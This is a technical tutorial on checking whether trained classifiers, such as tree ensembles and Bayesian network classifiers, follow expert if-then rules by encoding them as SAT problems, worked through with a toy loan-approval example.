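# Checking trained classifiers against if-then rules with SAT solvers

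## What it means to check a classifier against an if-then rule

A classifier is a trained function that assigns one class to each input. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "reject". Experts can often say in advance some of what the classifier should do, for example that an applicant with a good income and a good payment record should get the loan. This kind of requirement is an if-then rule, which says that every input that meets certain thresholds must receive a certain class. Ordinary training fits the classifier to past data without enforcing the rule, so someone has to check afterwards whether the classifier follows it.

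One way to check is by proof. An engineer translates the trained classifier and the negation of the rule into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the classifier follows the rule on every input that the formula covers. Any values the solver finds describe an input on which the classifier breaks the rule. Hardware and software engineers have long used SAT solvers to look for faults in their designs. The if-then query for classifiers is more recent and comes from *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski, 2024).

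### A loan classifier with 36 possible inputs

Rules with thresholds make sense only for ordinal features, meaning input variables whose values have an order, such as low, medium and high, or a number. A toy loan classifier with three of them is small enough to follow by hand:

| Ordinal feature | Values | A tree votes "approve" if |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 to 3, higher is more | Income is at least 2 |
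| PaymentHistory | 0 to 2, higher is better | PaymentHistory is at least 1 |
| Debt | 0 to 2, higher is more | Debt is 0 |

Each row describes a decision tree that makes a single test on one feature. Each tree votes for a class, and the classifier returns the class that gets at least two of the three votes. For an applicant with Income 3, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 0, the first and third trees vote to approve and the second votes to reject, so the classifier approves. There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible applicants.

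Now suppose that an expert at the bank proposes two rules.

- Rule A: if Income is at least 2 and PaymentHistory is at least 1, approve.
- Rule B: if Income is at least 1, approve.

The classifier follows Rule A and breaks Rule B.

### Adherence and its negation

The "if" part of a rule is its premise, and the inputs that meet it form the premise region. This region is a box because each condition narrows the range of one feature, and any feature the rule leaves out keeps its full range. For Rule A, the box contains the 12 applicants with Income 2 or 3, PaymentHistory 1 or 2, and any Debt. For Rule B, it contains 27 applicants.

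Write f(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to input x, R for the premise region and c for the class that the rule requires. The classifier adheres to the rule when

for all x in R, f(x) = c.

Rule A places no requirement on applicants outside its box, so a classifier that approved everybody would adhere to it. Adherence depends only on the classifier's outputs, not on whether approved applicants repay their loans. Adherence allows no exceptions, so a classifier that returns c on all but one of the inputs in R does not adhere.

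One rule can also imply another. Everyone in the box of Rule A is also in the box of Rule B, and both rules require approval, so any classifier that adheres to B must also adhere to A. The reverse does not hold, since the toy classifier adheres to A but not to B. Adding a condition to a rule's premise makes the rule weaker. When a classifier breaks a broad rule, an engineer can therefore narrow the premise and check whether the classifier still fails in the cases where the expert is surest.

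The solver works on the opposite statement. "Not everything in R gets class c" means the same as "something in R gets another class", so the negation of adherence is

there is an x in R with f(x) ≠ c.

A counterexample is an input that meets the rule's premise but that the classifier assigns to a class other than c. The rule holds for all inputs if there is no counterexample, so a SAT solver can check the rule by searching for one. The solver's formula joins three parts with "and": a description of how the classifier computes its output, the conditions of the premise, and the statement that the output is a class other than c. Stepka and colleagues build their formula this way. If the solver returns SAT, some input satisfies all three parts, and the engineer can read that input from the solution and run it through the classifier to confirm the violation. If the solver returns UNSAT, no counterexample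 exists and the classifier adheres to the rule.

A short loop can check all 36 applicants without a solver. But twenty features with five values each give 5^20 inputs, about 95 trillion, which would take roughly three years to check at a million per second. If a feature can be any real number in some range, there is no finite list to check. A solver avoids listing the inputs by reasoning about conditions that hold for many of them at once.

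### Why a test set cannot settle the question

The usual way to judge a classifier is to count its errors on a test set of records not used in training. One could check a rule similarly, by looking at the classes the classifier assigns to the test records in the premise region. A single violation is a counterexample, which proves that the classifier breaks the rule, but the absence of violations in the test set doesn't prove that the classifier always follows it.

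Suppose a fraction ε of the inputs that occur in practice are counterexamples. A test set of n independent records then contains no counterexample with probability (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1/10,000 and n = 3,000, this probability is about 0.74, so a classifier that breaks the rule would pass the test about three times out of four. A larger test set lowers the probability, but never to zero. If the population the test records are drawn from contains no counterexamples, ε is zero and adding more records from it cannot reveal a violation.

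The toy classifier illustrates this last case. If all the bank's past applicants had a PaymentHistory of at least 1 and no debt, the second and third trees would vote to approve every applicant, and Rule B would hold for every record in the bank's files. The rule would still be false of the classifier, but the bank would find out only when a different sort of applicant applied.

Something similar has happened with real data. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked classifiers that predict whether ground will shift sideways in an earthquake. Only four training observations satisfied one rule's premise, and all four agreed with the rule. One classifier still broke it, in a small part of the input space that a grid of 1.6 billion test points missed. This is perhaps unsurprising, because experts may well want a rule most where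 data are sparse, which is also where training constrains a classifier least.

In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) points out that a low error rate means errors are rare but doesn't show what kind of errors they will be. This matters much more for a self-driving car than for a film recommender, where the worst outcome is a poor recommendation. Ordinary software has the same problem. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper about software that serves as a medical device, describes how formal analysis of the control software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe found five timing faults before launch that the developers said testing would have missed.

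The test set is still necessary. A proof that a classifier adheres to Rule A does not show how often the classifier is right about applicants in general, and usually no one can write a rule for "gives the correct answer". Gisolfi therefore treats proofs as a supplement to statistical estimates.

### Literals, clauses and the SAT problem

A SAT solver reads formulas whose variables are either true or false. For a classifier, these variables might stand for facts such as "Income is at least 2" or "the first tree votes to approve". A literal is a variable, p, or its negation, ¬p. A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨, and is true when at least one of them is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, joins clauses with "and", written ∧, so that it is true only when every clause is. Here is one with four variables and three clauses:

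(¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ s) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬s) ∧ (q ∨ r)

The SAT problem, short for satisfiability, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Such a choice is called a satisfying assignment. Setting p and q to true and r and s to false satisfies the formula here, because ¬r makes the first two clauses true and q makes the third true. The answer is therefore SAT. If we add the single-literal clauses p and r, both variables have to be true. The first clause then requires s to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no satisfying assignment exists and the answer becomes UNSAT.

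In practice, the restrictions of CNF make it only slightly harder to describe a trained classifier. A standard procedure, the Tseitin transformation, efficiently turns any formula of true-or-false logic into CNF by adding variables that stand for parts of the original formula. The new formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the original does. Finding a description of the classifier that is both exact and reasonably compact is harder, and how to do that depends on the kind of classifier.

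### How a solver searches

Four variables allow only 16 assignments, which one could try in turn, but n variables allow 2^n, which is hopeless for even a few hundred variables. Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver picks a value for some variable and propagates the consequences. Whenever all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one must be true, and setting it may force further values. If every literal in some clause is false, the values picked so far cannot all be kept. The solver then traces which of them led to the conflict, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, undoes some of its choices and continues.

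The first version of the formula above, with three clauses, illustrates this. Suppose the solver guesses that p, q and r are true, in that order. The first clause now forces s to be true, which makes every literal of the second clause false. The solver traces the conflict back to p and r; q did not contribute. It therefore adds the clause ¬p ∨ ¬r and returns to the point where p was its only guess, dropping its guess about q. The new clause forces r to be false, and the third clause then forces q to be true. All the clauses now hold, so the solver reports SAT.

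That one learned clause rules out every assignment in which p and r are both true, a quarter of the total. It would still rule out a quarter if the formula had a thousand variables, and much of the method's power comes from this. *Dsat* (2026), a paper on a related solver, explains that a learned clause already follows from the formula, so adding it cannot remove or create a satisfying assignment. When a conflict arises and the solver has no guesses left to undo, the formula has no satisfying assignment and the answer is UNSAT. Solvers can also write a proof log of their steps, which a separate small program can check.

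Working solvers add many refinements to this core. *G-RRM* (2026) describes how current solvers such as CaDiCaL 3.0.0 score the variables to decide which to guess next. From time to time, solvers drop all their guesses and restart to avoid getting stuck in an unproductive part of the search. They keep the more useful learned clauses through these restarts and delete others to save memory.

No known method solves SAT quickly for every formula, and most researchers doubt that one exists. In the worst case, the running time of the known methods grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be rewritten as a SAT problem without much growth in size, so a method that was fast on every formula would also be fast on all of those problems.

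The worst case is a poor guide to practice, though. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, note that solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a 2023 survey article, attributes most of the progress in solvers to better algorithms rather than faster computers, based on a contest between 20-year-old solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on 20-year-old hardware.

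The usual explanation is that formulas from real applications have structure which a solver can exploit, while the worst cases are unusual. This structure is surprisingly hard to describe. Some formulas are provably easy because their clauses can be lined up so that, wherever the line is cut, at most a small fixed number of variables occur on both sides. A program can then work along the line and keep track of only those shared variables. But solvers are also fast on many industrial formulas that have no such layout. Singh and colleagues propose that some formulas split into a chain of chunks, where the solver can finish one chunk and carry only a short summary into the next. They prove that unsatisfiable formulas with a suitable split have short proofs, and that an idealised CDCL solver can find these proofs in polynomial time. The result covers certain formulas from the verification of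 arithmetic circuits. It relies on the solver making the right guesses, which a real solver is not guaranteed to do, and they say that a full explanation is still missing.

An engineer cannot predict from the size of a formula how long the solver will take to check a rule, and has to run the solver to find out, normally with a time limit. A run that reaches the limit leaves the rule undecided, since the solver has neither found a counterexample nor shown that none exists.

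## Writing a threshold rule as clauses

Most of the clauses in a rule check usually describe the classifier, and they vary with the type of classifier. Only a few clauses encode the premise and the wrong class, and these look much the same for a Bayesian network, a set of trees or a neural network.

### The query line by line

Stepka and colleagues set out the query as a short algorithm. It takes the encoded classifier, the required class c and a list of conditions of the form "feature X is at least t". They store t as a position in the ordered list of X's values, so for a feature with the values 600, 650 and 700, "at least 650" means "from the second value up". The steps are:

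1. Start with an empty formula F.
2. For each condition, go through the values of X from the threshold to the top and join their literals with "or". This gives one clause per condition.
3. Add the clauses of the encoded classifier to F.
4. Add the premise clauses from step 2.
5. Add the literal for the class that the rule forbids.
6. Give F to the solver.

For the toy loan classifier, the literal I=2 is true when Income is 2. The condition "Income is at least 2" becomes the clause (I=2) ∨ (I=3). Features that the rule does not mention get no clause, so the solver may give them any value.

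It is easy to mistakenly join the literals in step 2 with "and" instead of "or". That would require an applicant's income to be both 2 and 3, which is impossible, so the solver would return UNSAT and the rule would look proved even if the classifier breaks it. Running the query once without step 5 exposes the mistake, because the solver must then return SAT if any applicant meets the premise.

Step 3 is the same for every rule, so an engineer can translate the classifier once and check any number of rules against it by changing only the premise clauses and the class.

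### Value encoding and order encoding

The algorithm assumes one literal for each value of a feature. This is value encoding, and it needs extra clauses to make exactly one of the literals true. For Income, one clause requires at least one value,

(I=0) ∨ (I=1) ∨ (I=2) ∨ (I=3)

and six more, such as ¬(I=0) ∨ ¬(I=1), forbid each pair of values from being true together. PaymentHistory and Debt need four clauses each. The toy classifier's inputs thus take 10 literals and 15 clauses.

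Order encoding uses one literal for each statement "the feature is at least t". The lowest value needs no literal, since every applicant has an Income of at least 0. Seven literals remain: I≥1, I≥2, I≥3, P≥1, P≥2, D≥1 and D≥2. An Income of 2 makes the first two true and the third false. Four clauses keep the literals in order:

- ¬(I≥2) ∨ (I≥1)
- ¬(I≥3) ∨ (I≥2)
- ¬(P≥2) ∨ (P≥1)
- ¬(D≥2) ∨ (D≥1)

Without these clauses, the solver can return applicants who cannot exist. For example, the classifier follows the rule "if Income is at least 3 and PaymentHistory is at least 1, approve" because Rule A implies it. But without the second clause, the solver could make I≥3 true and I≥2 false. The income tree would then vote to reject an applicant with the highest income, and the solver would report a false counterexample.

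The last part of the formula is the class "reject". The classifier rejects when fewer than two trees vote to approve, or in other words when no two of them do. The three approving votes are I≥2, P≥1 and ¬(D≥1), which gives one clause for each pair:

- ¬(I≥2) ∨ ¬(P≥1)
- ¬(I≥2) ∨ (D≥1)
- ¬(P≥1) ∨ (D≥1)

The toy classifier is so small that these clauses cover steps 3 and 5 together. A larger ensemble needs separate literals for the votes and their totals. The next table gives both rules in full, with commas between clauses.

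| Part of the formula | Value encoding | Order encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Feature literals | 10 | 7 |
| Clauses that keep them consistent | 15 | 4 |
| Premise of Rule A | (I=2) ∨ (I=3), (P=1) ∨ (P=2) | I≥2, P≥1 |
| Premise of Rule B | (I=1) ∨ (I=2) ∨ (I=3) | I≥1 |
| Class is "reject" | (I=0) ∨ (I=1) ∨ (P=0), (I=0) ∨ (I=1) ∨ (D=1) ∨ (D=2), (P=0) ∨ (D=1) ∨ (D=2) | ¬(I≥2) ∨ ¬(P≥1), ¬(I≥2) ∨ (D≥1), ¬(P≥1) ∨ (D≥1) |

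Under order encoding, the solver checks Rule A without guessing. The rule's premise makes I≥2 and P≥1 true, which makes both literals of the first "reject" clause false, so the solver returns UNSAT. For Rule B, the solver only has to make I≥1 true. It might then make D≥1 and D≥2 true and the other four literals false, which satisfies all eight clauses. This assignment describes an applicant with Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2, whom all three trees vote to reject.

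Under value encoding, Rule A takes more work because none of its clauses has a single literal, so the solver has to begin with a guess. If it guesses Income 2, the first "reject" clause forces PaymentHistory to be 0, which contradicts the premise, and the solver must then rule out the other possibilities. Guns, Bleukx and colleagues (2026) offer a simple remedy in their paper on CPMpy, a library that translates constraints for many kinds of solver. They write "at least t" by excluding the values below t. Rule A's premise becomes the three single-literal clauses ¬(I=0), ¬(I=1) and ¬(P=0), which contradict the first "reject" clause at once. The two versions of the premise are logically equivalent, but only the second lets the solver propagate before it guesses.

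The number of consistency clauses also grows quadratically with the number of values in value encoding, but linearly in order encoding, according to *Proteus* (2013), a paper on choosing among solvers and encodings. For a feature with 100 values, value encoding needs 4,951 clauses if each pair of values gets its own clause, while order encoding needs 98. The gap is smaller in practice because "at most one" can be encoded more compactly, as Ulrich-Oltean, Nightingale and Walker (2023) do in *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints*.

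Order encoding is the natural choice for decision trees because their tests are already thresholds. Value encoding fits the decision diagrams that Stepka and colleagues build from Bayesian networks, because each node has one outgoing edge per value. A formula can also use both encodings, with clauses that link them. Ulrich-Oltean and colleagues do this with 2n − 3 variables for a feature with n values, since the lowest and highest values can each share a variable with the adjacent order literal. Guns and colleagues also offer a binary encoding, which needs only 7 literals for 100 values, but a threshold then no longer has its own literal. No encoding is best for every problem, and both groups treat the choice as an open research question.

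### Upper limits, ranges, several classes and "or"

For conditions other than "at least", only the range of the loop in step 2 changes. The rules in Stepka and colleagues' loan study mix "at most", "more than" and "equal to". In order encoding, each of these takes one or two clauses:

| Condition on feature x | Value encoding | Order encoding |
|---|---|---|
| At most t | "Or" of the values up to t | ¬(x≥t+1) |
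| From s to t | "Or" of the values from s to t | x≥s, ¬(x≥t+1) |
| Equal to v | x=v | x≥v, ¬(x≥v+1) |
| Not equal to v | ¬(x=v) | ¬(x≥v) ∨ (x≥v+1) |

The last row uses the observation in *Compiling Finite Domain Constraints to SAT with BEE* (2012) that a feature avoids the value v exactly when the literals on either side of v are equal. The ordering clauses already enforce one direction of that equality, so one new clause is enough.

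Value encoding also handles unordered features, such as the colour of a car. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) uses rules in which each feature may take any value from a set. One example rule predicts a risk of accident if the driver is junior or senior and the car is red, blue or green. Each set becomes one "or" clause, as before.

With two classes, the forbidden class is a single literal. If the bank's classifier could also refer an application to a human, the negation of "approve" would be the clause reject ∨ refer. Gisolfi encodes "any other class" this way for tree ensembles. The engineer also has to decide how to treat ties, because Gisolfi's basic vote-counting clauses leave them unbroken. An applicant for whom "approve" and "refer" get equally many votes has both class literals true and counts as a counterexample, even if the deployed classifier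 would settle the tie in favour of "approve". Stepka and colleagues describe their query as suitable for several classes, but they tested it only on two-class networks and leave networks with more classes to future work. A rule can also allow more than one class. For "do not reject", the engineer asserts only "reject".

Premises joined by "or" no longer describe one box. The rule "if Income is at least 2 and PaymentHistory is at least 1, or Income is 3 and Debt is 0, approve" has two boxes in its premise, and the classifier adheres to it exactly when it adheres to the rule for each box. Gisolfi splits such premises into separate queries, which also tells the engineer which half has failed. To keep everything in one query, the engineer can add a helper variable for each box, here a and b:

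- ¬a ∨ (I≥2)
- ¬a ∨ (P≥1)
- ¬b ∨ (I≥3)
- ¬b ∨ ¬(D≥1)
- a ∨ b

The helper variables are unnecessary for two small boxes but soon become essential as the number of boxes grows. Without them, the engineer has to multiply out the "or", which turns k boxes with m conditions each into m^k clauses. For 20 boxes with three conditions each, that is about 3.5 billion clauses, compared with 61 with the helper variables.

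### Features that can be any number

A real-valued feature can take infinitely many values, but the encoding needs only a finite set of intervals if the classifier uses the feature only in threshold tests. Suppose that Income is an amount in thousands and that the classifier tests only whether it is at least 40 and whether it is at least 75. The classifier then treats incomes of 41 and 74 identically, and three intervals cover every case: below 40, at least 40 but below 75, and 75 or more. In general, k different thresholds divide a feature's range into k + 1 intervals, which the encoding can treat as the feature's values. A rule that begins "if Income is at least 60" adds another threshold and splits the middle interval in two.

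Gisolfi applies order encoding to these cells, with one literal per threshold and ordering clauses between neighbouring thresholds across all the trees. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) uses value encoding, with one literal per interval, and adds auxiliary variables to keep the formula compact when there are many intervals. In both encodings, a satisfying assignment selects a cell for each feature, so it describes a box of inputs rather than a single input.

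The extra threshold for the rule is optional. When Gisolfi checks the surroundings of a data point, he widens the region to the nearest thresholds the trees already use. In the example, "at least 60" would become "at least 40". The widened rule covers more applicants, but the verdict is the same, because if the classifier rejects someone with an income of 45, it also rejects an otherwise identical applicant with 65, who meets the premise. The engineer only has to cut the returned box back to incomes of at least 60 before reporting it.

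Trees differ in how they treat inputs that fall exactly on a threshold. Gisolfi's trees send an input left when its value is at most the threshold, while the trees Kumar encodes do so only when the value is below it. If a rule requires approval at 40 or above and a tree votes to approve only above 40, an applicant with exactly 40 may be a real counterexample. The solver can find it only if the formula has separate literals for "at least 40" and "more than 40".

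The reduction does not work for neural networks. They multiply and add their inputs, so two incomes between the same two thresholds can produce different outputs.

### Checking several rules together

Experts usually supply more than one rule, and comparing the rules can make some queries unnecessary. When two rules require the same class and one premise region lies inside the other, as with Rules A and B, one query can settle both. If the classifier satisfies the broad rule, it also satisfies the narrow one, and any counterexample to the narrow rule is also a counterexample to the broad one. A second query is necessary only if the first shows that the classifier satisfies the narrow rule, or finds a counterexample to the broad rule that lies outside the narrow premise. The toy classifier's counterexample to Rule B has an Income of 1, which puts it outside Rule A's premise, so it leaves Rule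 A undecided.

Checking the rules in the right order can therefore save a check. Two of Kumar's rules forbid predicting sideways ground movement at sites that have weak shaking and are far from any free face, such as a riverbank. The narrower rule applies only if the ground is also flat. Of the five classifiers in his main comparison, four broke both rules and one followed both. Checking the narrow rule alone would have settled both results for the four that failed, and checking the broad rule alone would have done so for the one that passed. The narrow rule is therefore the better one to check first when an engineer expects violations.

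Several rules can also cover another one between them. "If Income is at least 2, approve" follows from two rules that add "and Debt is at most 1" and "and Debt is at least 1", though neither is enough alone. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give a test for this that takes one call to the solver and does not involve a classifier. It asks for an input that meets the premise of the rule in question but none of the others:

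(I≥2) ∧ (¬(I≥2) ∨ (D≥2)) ∧ (¬(I≥2) ∨ ¬(D≥1))

The first clause forces D≥2 to be true and D≥1 to be false, which the ordering clauses forbid. The solver therefore returns UNSAT, so the engineer can drop the rule from the list.

Rules that require different classes can conflict. Suppose the bank adds Rule C: if Debt is 2, reject. Four applicants meet the premises of both Rule A and Rule C, those with Income 2 or 3, PaymentHistory 1 or 2, and Debt 2. A classifier gives each applicant one class, so no classifier can follow both rules. If the rules are checked separately, the toy classifier passes Rule A and fails Rule C, and an engineer might waste time trying to repair it. Looking for conflicts before checking any classifier avoids this. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap on every feature, so comparing the thresholds is enough. When some combinations of values are impossible,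 Siala and colleagues add clauses that exclude them and use the solver to check whether any permitted input meets both premises. In their example, a clause excludes unemployed people with salaries above 50,000.

If each rule requires a single class, checking the rules in pairs is enough to find every conflict. If rules may allow several classes, pairwise checks can miss conflicts. For example, "do not reject", "do not refer" and "do not approve" are compatible two at a time, but together they leave no class for an applicant who meets all three premises.

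The same kind of query can also produce rules. Izza and colleagues start from one classified input, find a minimal set of features whose values are enough to fix the class, and then widen the range of values allowed for each of those features as long as the solver confirms that the class cannot change. For example, the toy classifier approves an applicant with Income 3, PaymentHistory 2 and Debt 0. The values of Income and PaymentHistory are enough to fix the class. Income can then widen to 2 or 3 and PaymentHistory to 1 or 2, which gives Rule A. Considering the features in a different order can lead to a different rule. An expert could compare these rules with the ones the bank wants.

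### A shortcut for monotone classifiers

This kind of rule can be checked without a solver if the classifier is monotone, meaning that raising any given feature can push the output in only one direction. In the toy classifier, raising Income or PaymentHistory can turn "reject" into "approve" but never the reverse, and raising Debt can only turn "approve" into "reject". This is true of each tree's vote, so it is also true of the majority vote.

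For a rule that requires approval, let w be the worst applicant in the premise region, with the lowest permitted value of each feature that helps and the highest permitted value of each feature that hurts. Any other applicant in the region differs from w only in ways that cannot turn an approval into a rejection. Evaluating the classifier once, on w, is therefore enough to check the rule. If the classifier approves w, it approves everyone in the region, and if it rejects w, then w is a counterexample.

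For Rule A, the worst corner is Income 2, PaymentHistory 1 and Debt 2. The first two trees vote to approve, so the rule holds. For Rule B, the worst corner is Income 1, PaymentHistory 0 and Debt 2, where all three trees vote to reject, so the rule fails. Debt appears in neither rule, but it still has to take its worst value.

Checking a rule that requires a class in the middle of the order takes two evaluations. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a monotone classifier gives the same class at the lowest and highest corners of a box, it gives that class everywhere in between. In the paper's example, a student's score is the larger of two numbers: 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and the mark for an optional project. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. Izza and colleagues use the same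 example and derive the rule that a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8 give a B. At the lowest corner, with 7 for the project and 0 for everything else, the score is 7. At the highest corner, with 6.6 for the quiz, 8.8 for the project and 10 for both exam and homework, it is 8.98. Both scores earn a B, so every combination of marks that meets the rule's conditions does too.

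The shortcut can miss violations if the classifier is not monotone. Suppose the income tree voted to approve only when Income was exactly 2. The corner for Rule A would still give "approve", but an applicant with Income 3, PaymentHistory 1 and Debt 2 would get only one vote and be a counterexample. The shortcut never reports a false violation, because a rejection at the corner breaks the rule for any classifier.

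If the bank rules out some combinations of values as impossible, the worst corner may be one of them. Approval there still proves the rule, but after a rejection the rule may or may not hold. The same problem arises with a condition on a real-valued input, such as "Income is more than 40", because the corner at exactly 40 lies just outside the premise.

When only some features are monotone, the shortcut still makes the query smaller. The engineer fixes the monotone features at their worst values, and the solver searches over the rest. Kumar trained one of his tree ensembles with monotonicity constraints on three of its four features. For a rule that forbids a prediction of ground movement, the solver would then have to search only over the slope of the ground.

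A monotonic classifier can still violate a rule, as the toy classifier and Rule B show. Kumar makes the same point about his classifiers, whose constraints fix the direction of a feature's effect but not the level of the output at a given threshold.

An engineer who did not build monotonicity into the classifier has to prove it first, which may take longer than the rule check. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) notes that deciding whether a Bayesian network classifier is monotone is hard in general, but takes only quadratic time in the size of its decision diagram once the diagram is available. For an ensemble of 100 trees, Kumar needed 480 seconds to prove monotonicity in one feature by comparing two copies of the whole ensemble. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total, and this is enough because a sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing.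 But checking trees separately can miss an ensemble that is monotone even though some of its trees are not. His rule queries on ensembles of this size typically took less than five seconds each, so relying on monotonicity saves little time unless it is already guaranteed.

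## Bayesian network classifiers and the loan-approval study

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables, with a table of probabilities for each one. An arrow from CreditWorthiness to Income means that the table for Income lists how common each income level is among creditworthy applicants and among the others. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete set of values, and from these products a program can work out how likely an applicant with given features is to be creditworthy. People can build such a network from data, expert judgement or both, which Stepka and colleagues see as a particular advantage in medicine.

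### From a probability to a class

If-then rules refer to classes, but a Bayesian network outputs a probability, so the bank has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves every applicant whose probability of being creditworthy is at least 0.5 and rejects the rest. This makes the classifier a yes-or-no function of the applicant's features.

Quite different tables can therefore produce the same classifier. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, analyze a network for three pregnancy tests with a threshold of 0.9. In its tables, the probability of pregnancy before any test is 0.87, but any value from 0.684 up to just under 0.970 would give the same class for every combination of test results. The classes also stay the same if the urine test's false negative rate falls from 27% to 10% and its false positive rate from 10.7% to 5%.

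The toy loan classifier could also have come from a Bayesian network. Suppose that half of all applicants are creditworthy and that three facts count in an applicant's favour: Income of at least 2, PaymentHistory of at least 1, and no debt. Each fact holds for three quarters of creditworthy applicants and one quarter of the others, and nothing else about the features is informative. In naive Bayes, the simplest such network, the features are independent once the class is known, so each fact multiplies the odds of creditworthiness by 3 if it holds and divides them by 3 if it doesn't. The odds start at 1, so they end at 27, 3, 1/3 or 1/27 when three, two, one or none of the facts hold. A probability threshold of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, so the bank approves applicants for whom at least two of the facts hold, exactly as the three voting trees do.

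Changing the threshold can change the classifier. If the bank raises it to 0.8 (odds of 4), only applicants with all three favourable facts get a loan. Rule A then fails, because someone with a good income, a good payment history and some debt has a probability of only 0.75. A compiled diagram describes the classifier at one threshold only, so the bank generally has to compile a new diagram and repeat the checks when it changes the threshold. However, any counterexample to a rule that requires approval remains one at a higher threshold, because raising the threshold never turns a rejection into an approval.

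### Merging partial applications

Each level of a decision diagram tests one feature, with an edge for each value, and every path ends in a class. Without merging, a diagram for the toy classifier would have 36 paths, one for each applicant. Chan and Darwiche's method keeps the diagram small by merging partial applications that must lead to the same decisions whatever the values of the remaining features.

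In a naive Bayes network, the features seen so far affect the decision only through the current odds, so two partial applications with the same odds can share a node. Partial applications with different odds can also share a node if both odds fall within its equivalence interval, the range of odds that lead to the same decisions. The algorithm computes these intervals from the bottom up. For example, suppose the decision depends only on Debt, so that an applicant is approved without debt and rejected with it. Approval requires that three times the current odds be at least 1, and rejection requires that a third of the current odds be below 1, so the interval contains odds of at least 1/3 and below 3.

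The table shows the whole diagram. Nodes h0 and h1 test PaymentHistory after zero and one favourable facts, and nodes d0, d1 and d2 test Debt after zero, one and two.

| Node | Feature | Next node for each value | Odds on arrival | Odds with the same decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | Income | 0 or 1: h0; 2 or 3: h1 | 1 | 1/3 to below 3 |
| h0 | PaymentHistory | 0: d0; 1 or 2: d1 | 1/3 | 1/9 to below 1 |
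| h1 | PaymentHistory | 0: d1; 1 or 2: d2 | 3 | 1 to below 9 |
| d0 | Debt | any: reject | 1/9 | below 1/3 |
| d1 | Debt | 0: approve; 1 or 2: reject | 1 | 1/3 to below 3 |
| d2 | Debt | any: approve | 9 | 3 or more |

The interval at the root, odds from 1/3 to below 3, means the bank could estimate the share of creditworthy applicants at anywhere from 25% to just under 75% without changing any decision.

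Merging also limits the size of the diagram. A level cannot have more nodes than there are combinations of the features already tested, or more than the number of combinations of the remaining features plus one. The second limit holds because, as the odds on arrival rise from zero, the remaining combinations switch from "reject" to "approve" and never switch back, so N combinations allow at most N + 1 different sets of decisions. For the toy classifier, these limits add up to 11 nodes, and the diagram has 8, counting the two classes.

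The first limit is tight near the top of the diagram and the second near the bottom, so the widest level is around the middle. With n features of at most b values each, the diagram has on the order of b^(n/2) nodes and takes time on the order of n·b^(n/2) to build. This is still exponential, but with half the exponent of listing all the inputs. Chan and Darwiche generated random naive Bayes classifiers with 30 yes-or-no features, which have about a billion possible inputs. The diagrams averaged about 66,000 nodes with the features in random order and about 50,000 with the features sorted by how strongly they bear on the class. A classifier trained on a mushroom data set had around 10^14 possible inputs, but its diagram had only 43,638 nodes.

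### Networks with hidden variables

Most Bayesian networks are not naive. They contain hidden variables, which the classifier never observes, and these make features informative about each other, so the odds so far are no longer a sufficient summary. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes how researchers extended the method from naive Bayes to tree-shaped networks and then to arbitrary ones. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) introduced the compiler for arbitrary networks, which Stepka and colleagues use.

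The compiler looks for a variable H that separates the features already tested, u, from the remaining ones, v. Once the value of H is known, u and the class carry no further information about v. With a threshold t, the classifier then returns "yes" exactly when

Σ_h w_h(u) · P(v | h) ≥ 0, where w_h(u) = P(yes, u, h) − t · P(u, h).

The features already tested affect the answer only through the weights w_h(u), one for each value of H. Suppose H has two values. If both weights are positive, the answer is "yes" whatever the remaining features are, and if both are negative, it is "no". If the signs differ, the answer depends on whether the ratio of P(v | h) for the two values of H is above or below a cut-off. Two partial inputs can share a node if their cut-offs separate the remaining feature combinations in the same way.

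The master's thesis *Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019), which covers the same algorithm, illustrates this with a small network that has four yes-or-no features, A, G, F and M, two hidden variables and a threshold of 0.5. The hidden variable N1 separates A from the other three features. The thesis's probability tables imply that the classifier outputs "yes" when G, F and M together favour N1 = 1 over N1 = 0 by a factor of at least 5/3 if A is 0, or at least 7/9 if A is 1. The eight combinations of G, F and M give factors between 0.27 and 3.05, and only one of them, 1.35, lies between the two cut-offs. A therefore matters only when F is 1 and G and M are 0. The whole network reduces to the rule "yes if F is 1 and at least one of A, G and M is 1".

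The algorithm tests the features in blocks, with a separating variable at each boundary between blocks. When that variable has two values, the counting argument from naive Bayes still works at the boundary, except that the ratio may now have to lie on either side of the cut-off. This at most doubles the number of possible sets of decisions. There is no such limit inside a block, so the guarantee on time and size depends on the network's structure. If a network has no separating variable, all its features form one block and the compiler may have to consider every input.

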